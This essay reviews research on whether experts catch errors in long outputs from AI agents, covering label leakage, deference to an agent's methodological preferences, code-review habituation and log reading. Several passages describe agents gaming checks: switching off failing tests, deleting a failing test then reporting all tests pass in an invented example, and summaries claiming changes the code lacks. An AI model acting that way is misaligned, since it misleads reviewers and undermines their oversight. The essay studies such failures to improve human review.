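People who had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures than those who only had to say "incorrect", so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement, but overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people's criterion stricter without clearly changing their sensitivity. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, and neither did starting with three correct or three wrong figures.

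Among the 1,230 participants who had filled in a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured participants who objected readily. They could lose that advantage if errors were rare.

Beck and colleagues didn't measure expertise, so their experiment can't show whether it matters, although Sneider writes that attitudes predicted error detection better than expertise did. The participants were online workers who had typically done hundreds of small tasks on all kinds of subjects. An accountant who specialises in emissions might well have caught the conceptual error, but as far as we know none took part.

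### A model that predicts its own definition

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, did compare people with more and less expertise, on a task much closer to what agents do at work. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent while thinking aloud. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. Everyone had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Their employer had used this task to hire data scientists. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

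The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions, so anyone doing the task had to invent a stand-in. In pilot tests, the agent's stand-in was circular. For example, it might label employees as likely to leave if they worked late and had few meetings, and then train a model to predict that label from their late work and their meetings. The model would score above 90%, but only because it had learned the agent's own definition, a problem data scientists call label leakage.

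An expert could notice this error in two ways. They could compare the code that defines leaving with the code that makes the prediction, as they would to find a delocalized defect. They could also find the score suspiciously good, because resignations are hard to predict, much as the fire lieutenant found the living room too hot for a small kitchen fire.

The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own experience, practice and confidence in data science. The experts included all five data scientists.

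| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 51% | 22% |
| Average score for the soundness of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Had label leakage, among those who trained a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

None of the 11 people whose models had leakage noticed it. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it.

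The four participants who chose the method themselves and questioned the agent's results in detail were all experts. Novices more often pasted the instructions into the agent and accepted what came back. One designer sent only two prompts, the second asking the agent whether its work met all the requirements. The result was complete, but the designer could not explain how the model worked and did not know that the data were missing the crucial information. Another novice had several agents criticise one another's work, but this did not reveal the leakage either.

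These habits affected people's understanding more than the quality of the result. The four who questioned the agent most closely finished 16% of the task on average, while the nine who reviewed its work superficially finished 79%. Their average soundness scores were closer, at 62% and 52%. With so few people, the difference in soundness between experts and novices could easily be due to chance.

Expertise also didn't guarantee a careful review. Three of the eight experts pasted in the instructions and checked the results superficially, as most of the novices did. One of them handed the work to three more agents, ran out of time before reading the final output, and told the researchers, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." Three experts scored zero for understanding.

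The time limit may have made experts look worse than they are. Job applicants originally had several days for the task, and an expert who had finished only a small part after 30 minutes might have produced a sound analysis in that time. But people also have deadlines in ordinary work, and an agent can produce material faster than they can check it.

Participants were poor judges of their own work. Those who had trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were not better. The researchers also judged seven of the 12 novices to be less involved when working with agents during the session than the novices had said they usually were. The unfamiliar task may explain some of this difference.

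Ma and colleagues used a GPT-5.6 model from OpenAI to suggest scores for the finished analyses, then checked every score themselves. They corrected 15 of the 160 scores, mostly on the item about whether the model in the analysis was sound, where the AI too sometimes overlooked leakage.

### Seeded flaws without an agent

The researchers didn't plant the leakage, but they did plant flaws in a plan and an analysis that the same 20 people reviewed without AI. Seventy percent objected when the work left out people who hadn't adopted the tool under study, a flaw that anyone could find by reading the text and thinking about it.

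One flaw that nobody caught required comparing the text with the results. The analysis reported correlations of around −0.005, which is practically zero, but the text explained what a negative correlation would mean. It should have said that there was no relationship to explain. As with the two lamp counts in the council report, a reviewer has to compare the number with the explanation, though here they were probably not far apart.

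These tasks come close to directly testing whether experts catch more seeded errors than novices, but the catch rates above combine the two groups and leave out false alarms. The EduPanel study, Shi and colleagues' experiment and the study of code labelled as AI-written didn't compare experts with novices on seeded errors either. Ma's leakage result suggests that noticing a conceptual error sometimes requires expertise, but it is based on two people.

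### Following an agent's preference

Many of the choices an analyst makes have no single right answer, so nobody can count errors in them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of how far an agent can influence such choices. Fifty professionals who specialise in estimating cause and effect spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to find out whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

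Participants made four decisions about the analysis. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of the options. For example, participants could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. They could compare the yields of farms with and without advice, adjusting for other differences, or compare how much yields in the two groups had changed over time. Experts could defend either option in each case.

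For each decision, the researchers tossed a coin to determine which option the agent would favour. They instructed the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants didn't know about the coin toss or the instructions.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin decided which option the agent favoured, so they would have chosen it about half of the time if the agent had no influence. This means people were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Having already taken a side did little to protect them, as they were 53 points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option. People also gave up their first answers in the heart-sound trial, but here the option they switched to was just as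 reasonable.

The small decisions had a large combined effect. The coin tosses alone let the researchers predict 82% of the final recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis. The agent's direct push for one recommendation had a smaller estimated effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion more through the choice of method than by arguing for it.

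The trial measured deference, so the 86% is not a rate of missed errors. Someone with no strong preference between two good options loses nothing by accepting a reasoned suggestion, and a persuasive colleague might have had a similar effect. The analysts might also have resisted if the agent had argued for something clearly wrong. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is a minor weakness for an effect as large as 72 points, but a greater concern for the smaller effects.

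The participants' explanations matter more for reviewing. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Suppose a manager reads one of these analyses and asks why it measures yield per hectare. The analyst gives a good reason, and the manager concludes that an expert has weighed the options. But the analyst may have taken that reason from the agent, in which case the manager has heard only the agent's case, first in the analysis and then from the analyst. An analyst who has adopted the agent's reasons will also expect what the agent produced, so a flaw in the approach is less likely to surprise them.

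### Expertise in real coding sessions

Experts may still do better with agents over a whole task, even if they miss errors and adopt the agent's preferences. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce.

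Claude also judged whether the session had succeeded. "Verified" success required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The figures below compare sessions of the same kind, from the same month and with tasks of similar value.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
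| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

"Trouble" included errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and complaints from the user. Verified success after trouble rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. On most of these measures, the largest improvement was between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Job titles mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

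These results fit the idea that knowledge of a subject helps people recover from errors, but part of the relationship comes from how expertise was rated. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and by what the user asked Claude to verify. Someone who spots a mistake and gets the agent to fix it will therefore look more expert and also be more likely to finish successfully. A fairer test would measure people's expertise before they start.

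The analysis also measures success at the task, which can hide missed errors. If the agent switches off a failing test and the user doesn't notice, the session may count as a verified success. Anthropic had no information about what happened to the work afterwards, when such an error might be discovered. An expert who notices the disabled test and has to abandon the approach could score worse on this measure than a novice who didn't check.

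People in the troubled sessions mostly already knew that something was wrong, as in Vessey's debugging study. Experts' better results in those sessions are therefore evidence that they were better at diagnosing and fixing errors, or at directing the agent to do so, rather than at detecting them.

Experts also gave themselves more to review. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Precise instructions probably let the agent do more before it has to stop and ask. But at 240 words a minute, an expert would need more than 13 minutes to read the output from one prompt, and a novice two and a half, before checking any of it against the code.

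## Which mechanisms carry over to long outputs from AI agents

Each mechanism behind expert error detection works only under certain conditions. For example, chess masters lose most of their memory advantage on random positions because those contain few familiar patterns. An agent's output meets some of these conditions better than others. Few researchers have tested the mechanisms directly on agents' work, so the conclusions below rest partly on evidence from other material.

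| Mechanism | What it needs | Whether agent output provides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chunks | Familiar local patterns | Usually in code and prose, less often in logs | Carries over |
| Schemas and conventions | Sound work that follows known patterns, and errors that break them | The form is familiar, but many errors follow it too | Carries over in part |
| First impressions | A whole that the reviewer can see at once, with visible traces of errors | Rarely | Untested |
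| Expectations about absences | Knowledge of what should be there, and a record that would show it | The record often exists, but few reviewers know what to expect in it | Carries over in part |
| Skilled memory for long texts | Understanding of the text, and cues that link its parts | Varies with the text and the reader | Untested |

### Familiar patterns in an agent's code

Small chunks should carry over best. A programmer who has learned that dividing by the length of a list fails when the list is empty can recognise that danger in anyone's code. In *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 8 of 20 developers said many faults in AI-generated code resemble those people make. But almost all 20 also knew of bugs specific to AI, for which a reviewer may have no stored pattern. *AIRA* (2026) argues that AI-generated code tends to fail quietly, for example by catching an error and carrying on as if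 nothing had happened. If that's right, reviewers will need to learn to spot error handlers that do nothing, but this shouldn't take long because the pattern is small and local.

Schemas help reviewers predict larger parts of a change. Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own work queues. In 23 of the reviews, they gathered context before inspecting the code. One reviewer read only the title of a change that would count a certain kind of data request, guessed how the author had done it, and found that solution in the code. The reviewers compared each change with the solution they expected and with the one they considered ideal.

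Agents' code usually looks conventional, which should make such predictions easier. Experts had no reliable advantage over novices on working programs that broke conventions, so an agent that follows conventions lets experts use more of what they know. But an agent can also write a faulty line in conventional form. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-generated code in real projects, found signs of this in code that looked correct on its own but did not fit the code around it.

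### When polish stops being a clue

Reviewers have long treated good form as a sign of good content. Andrew, in *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*, describes how this changed for a team of technical writers working on Google's Chrome browser. The team used to assume that a subject expert's draft was accurate, even if it was badly written. Now polished drafts arrive with errors, sometimes because an AI tool changed the code or the meaning while tidying the text. The editors have to check whether the software really has the functions a draft describes, which requires technical knowledge.

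Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a similar change in 2.1 million papers posted online before peer review. They used word patterns to identify papers probably written with a language model. Within this group, papers with more complex writing were less likely to be published, while the opposite was true of the other papers. Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The papers date from before July 2024, so newer models may have changed the pattern again.

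Kusumegi and colleagues measured quality by peer reviewers' decisions. Complex prose did not help papers written with a model, so the reviewers were apparently judging something else. The loss of complex prose as a clue to quality may therefore matter more to people who screen work quickly by its style than to expert reviewers.

Programmers report the same problem with tidy code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a theory of code review from programmers' blog posts and online discussions. They propose that clean, conventional AI code makes reviewers read less carefully, while scepticism makes them read more carefully but more slowly. They also propose that reviewers judge code less well when nobody can explain why it was written that way. Nobody has yet tested these hypotheses.

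Kostakos (2026) recommends in *Ignore the Writing* that peer reviewers mostly disregard the writing. That might stop them from giving credit for polish, but they would still have to read closely enough to notice conflicting statements.

A quick first impression of an agent's work is hard to trust. Radiologists can get a useful first impression of a mammogram because they see the whole image at once and because diseased tissue seems to differ in ways they have learned to perceive. A reviewer can't see 14 files at once, and a glance at a report mostly shows its layout and style. No one has tested whether experienced reviewers can pick out faulty agent output at a glance, but there is little reason to expect that they can.

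Knowledge of the subject carries over, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents almost every day. In one case, one wrong condition in an agent's code had invalidated a whole experiment, and the researcher caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. Similarly, only expert data scientists noticed or avoided a circular definition in an agent's data analysis.

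Subject knowledge helps less when a fault doesn't show in the results. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, compared reviews by graduate students with reviews by four AI agents on 72 student data analyses. The students often missed code that ran normally but calculated the wrong thing, such as a disease model that counted recoveries where it needed new infections. But of the 271 problems that the students raised and all four agents missed, 58% were about the interpretation of results or the argument. The researchers did not check every point that only the agents raised, so some may have been false alarms.

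### Longer outputs, or just more of them?

The typical code change from an agent is about as long as one from a person. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people. The median change had three files and 90 lines for agents, and four files and 88 lines for people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents changed slightly fewer files. Length is therefore a problem in particular jobs. The people Suh and colleagues interviewed had runs that lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours, and some needed over two hours to make sense of the results.

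When a change is large, reviewers pay less attention to each file. At the rate Rahman and colleagues found, a file's odds of getting a comment would be about a third as high in a 14-file change as in a two-file change. Gonçalves and colleagues watched experienced reviewers and found that they mostly read small changes from start to finish. The reviewers divided larger changes into parts or sorted the code by difficulty, usually reviewing the easy parts first. One said that they trust the automated tests if a change is "really really big".

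Skilled memory could help a reader connect distant parts of a long output. It depends on understanding the text, which a reader can do whether a person or an agent wrote it. But nobody has tested whether skilled memory helps experts catch contradictions in long agent reports.

Experienced reviewers don't seem to rely on memory alone. In two of the 25 reviews that Gonçalves and colleagues observed, people who had reviewed a large change in parts then reread all of it to check that it was consistent.

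Connecting a change to the rest of the program also places demands on a reviewer's memory. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many references. If AI-generated code often fails to fit the code around it, reviewers will miss some faults unless they look at that code too.

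### Reading a log of actions

An engineer may have read thousands of code changes but only a few logs of what an agent did. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 12 experienced users of coding agents said they wanted to see more than the final result, but doubted agents' summaries because these often describe actions without evidence. Another 20 people then answered multiple-choice questions about ten excerpts from real logs. With the original text, they got 76% right and took about 100 seconds per question. With a diagram that showed the steps as a branching path and failed actions in red, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question.

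The participants had all used coding agents, so ordinary experience evidently didn't make the plain logs easy to read. The questions also told them what to look for, so a reviewer who doesn't know whether anything is wrong would probably do worse with either version.

Logs also list events chronologically, which is rarely the order of a reviewer's questions. All 12 people Suh and colleagues interviewed had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 when the design called for 2,000. To notice an error like this in a log, a reviewer has to find the right line and already expect 2,000.

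Missing steps are even harder to detect. Sometimes the reviewer knows what to expect from the agent's own description. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,247 pull requests by agents, in which the most common mismatch was a described change that the code did not contain. A reviewer can catch this by checking the code for each change the description mentions. If the agent neither took a necessary step nor mentioned it, the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

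AI reviewers may also miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and several AI systems together caught 93. All seven errors they missed were deletions of information from the papers. Seven is a small number, but the result resembles people's difficulty in learning from symbols that are absent.

### Agents that change before reviewers learn their habits

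A reviewer might also learn how a particular agent tends to go wrong. According to Kahneman and Klein, skilled intuition requires a regular environment and practice with quick feedback. These conditions are hard to meet if a new model replaces the old one every few months. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who learns over a year that an AI's advice on elderly patients is reliable. If an update improves the AI overall but makes its advice on those patients worse, the doctor will still trust that advice.

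Reviewers change how they treat agents' code as they see more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approvals of human code in the same projects fell over the same months. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the rise in approvals of agents' code remained after accounting for the date and the size of the code change.

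Yu and colleagues think people were probably getting used to approving. But the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers didn't measure how good the code was. If the code had improved, it made sense to approve more of it. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agents' pull requests that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human code. So more people may have been reviewing agents' code even as individual reviewers became more lenient.

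A reviewer's knowledge of one agent's habits can go out of date quickly, while knowledge of programming or statistics stays useful through many updates. This is another reason to expect subject knowledge to carry over better than a feel for a particular agent.

### Five errors in one delivery

In an invented example, a bike-hire company asks an agent for a program that forecasts how many bikes each station will need the next day, so that vans can deliver them overnight. The agent returns changes to 14 files, a six-page summary and a log of 300 steps. To test the reviewers, someone has planted five errors:

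1. **A broken convention.** In this project, functions with names that start with `get_` only read data. In file 3, the new function `get_stations` also deletes any station without a hire in the past month, including those closed for the winter.
2. **A delocalized defect.** File 2 numbers the days of the week from Monday, so Monday is 0. File 12 numbers them from Sunday, so the vans follow Monday's forecast on Sunday.
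3. **A missing test.** The forecast fails for new stations, which have no past hires. The agent wrote a test for this at step 190, saw it fail, and deleted it at step 204. At step 296, all 48 remaining tests pass.
4. **A contradiction.** Page 1 of the summary says that the forecast would reduce the time stations stand empty by 18%. A table on page 5 shows a fall from 400 hours a week to 348, which is 13%.
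5. **A wrong method.** The agent set aside random days from the past two years to test the forecast, and built it from the rest. The forecast could therefore learn from the days just after each test day, which it can't do in real use. This makes it look more accurate than it is.

A programmer who knows the project has a good chance of catching the broken convention, because the name creates an expectation that a delete command violates within a few lines. A newcomer who doesn't know the convention might see nothing odd, and even a veteran might assume the agent was deleting old data on purpose.

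The conflict in day numbers is harder to catch because both systems are common. Python can number the week from Monday and JavaScript from Sunday, so each file matches a familiar pattern. To notice the conflict, a reviewer has to remember file 2 while reading file 12, or go back and check. Someone who has made this mistake before may have learned to ask which day is 0 whenever days appear as numbers. Then a small chunk prompts the comparison, and the reviewer doesn't need an exceptional memory.

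The missing test leaves no trace in the 14 files because the agent created and deleted it during the run. A reviewer who has only the files must think of new stations unprompted. Someone who has opened a station would be more likely to think of them than a better programmer who hasn't. The log contains the evidence, but reading 300 steps at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, and deleting a file can look like routine tidying. The statement that all tests pass is true but doesn't reveal the problem.

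A reader needs no knowledge of bikes or programming to catch the contradiction, but does have to remember the 18% for four pages and calculate the percentage from the table. Both pages give the same gist, that stations would be empty less often, so a reader who remembers only the gist will find them consistent.

The wrong method is probably the hardest to catch. Random test sets are standard practice for many kinds of data, so the agent's choice fits a schema that most analysts have. Someone who has built forecasts would expect the test days to come last, or might find the accuracy too good. Others could read every line without noticing a problem. In one trial, analysts took the agent's side in 86% of decisions between reasonable methods, so even specialists may accept the choice if the summary defends it well.

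One expert is therefore unlikely to be the best judge of all five errors. The company might do better with a programmer from the project and a forecaster than with two programmers.

### Review practices that follow from the mechanisms

Several practices could create the conditions that these mechanisms need. Researchers have tested some of them, though mostly on code that people wrote.

| Practice | Errors it might catch in the example | Evidence |
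|---|---|---|
| Write down expectations before reading | Broken convention, missing test, wrong method | Untested in this form |
| Review smaller units | Broken convention | Tested: fewer false alarms, but no more defects found |
| Put related parts together | Day numbers | Tested: promising but uncertain |
| List claims and cross-check them | Contradiction, missing test | Untested |
| Show the log as a diagram | Missing test | Tested with questions about excerpts: more correct answers |

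Before opening the delivery, the programmer could write down what a sound version should contain. The list might include tests for new, full and closed stations, no deleted data, and a trial of the forecast on the most recent days. The programmer should write it before reading the agent's summary, which would otherwise shape their expectations. Some of the reviewers in Gonçalves and colleagues' study similarly agreed on a solution with the author before the review.

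In the closest tests, people committed to a judgment before they saw an AI's advice, and the results were mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that techniques of this kind reduced excessive reliance on AI more dependably than explanations did. But three such techniques failed in an experiment with 373 people who judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, and committing first did not help with heart sounds either. Written expectations might work better because a reviewer can check the output against each one, whereas a disagreement with an AI doesn't show who is wrong. However, writing a list of expectations could also narrow the reviewer's attention to the items on it.

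Reviewers have less to keep in mind when they review work in smaller units. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, splitting a change in two reduced false alarms but did not help reviewers find more defects. Reviewers who saw the split change also suggested 19 improvements, compared with seven from those who saw it whole, though this difference could be due to chance.

A bad split could make this problem worse. If one person reviews files 1 to 7 and another reviews 8 to 14, neither will see both ways of numbering the days, so files that exchange information should stay together. In the one experiment that compared these arrangements directly, reviewers found more defects per hour when related parts were next to each other, but the difference was not reliable. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test in which 29 expert reviewers saw files in an order based on which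 were likely to need attention. They wrote 23% more comments than with alphabetical order and were somewhat better at identifying the files with problems.

Reading the tests first may also help. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who did this found more defects in the tests and just as many in the rest of the code. The experiment doesn't show whether they were better at noticing missing tests.

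A list of claims would put the 18% next to the 400 and 348 hours. It could also include "all 48 tests pass", with a note of who wrote the tests and whether the agent changed or deleted any. Estes and colleagues propose that software should extract such facts from the log and link each one to the step it came from, but they have not yet tested this with reviewers.

*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no reliable difference between people who used a checklist and people who read code in their own way. General checklists are a poor guide to how well a list of claims would work, though, because the claims come from the work under review and each has something specific to check it against.

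How much effort checking takes will probably matter too. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on an AI only when checking its answer was easier than doing the task alone. Few reviewers will spend 50 minutes reading the whole log, but they could follow a link from "all 48 tests pass" to the deletion at step 204 in seconds.
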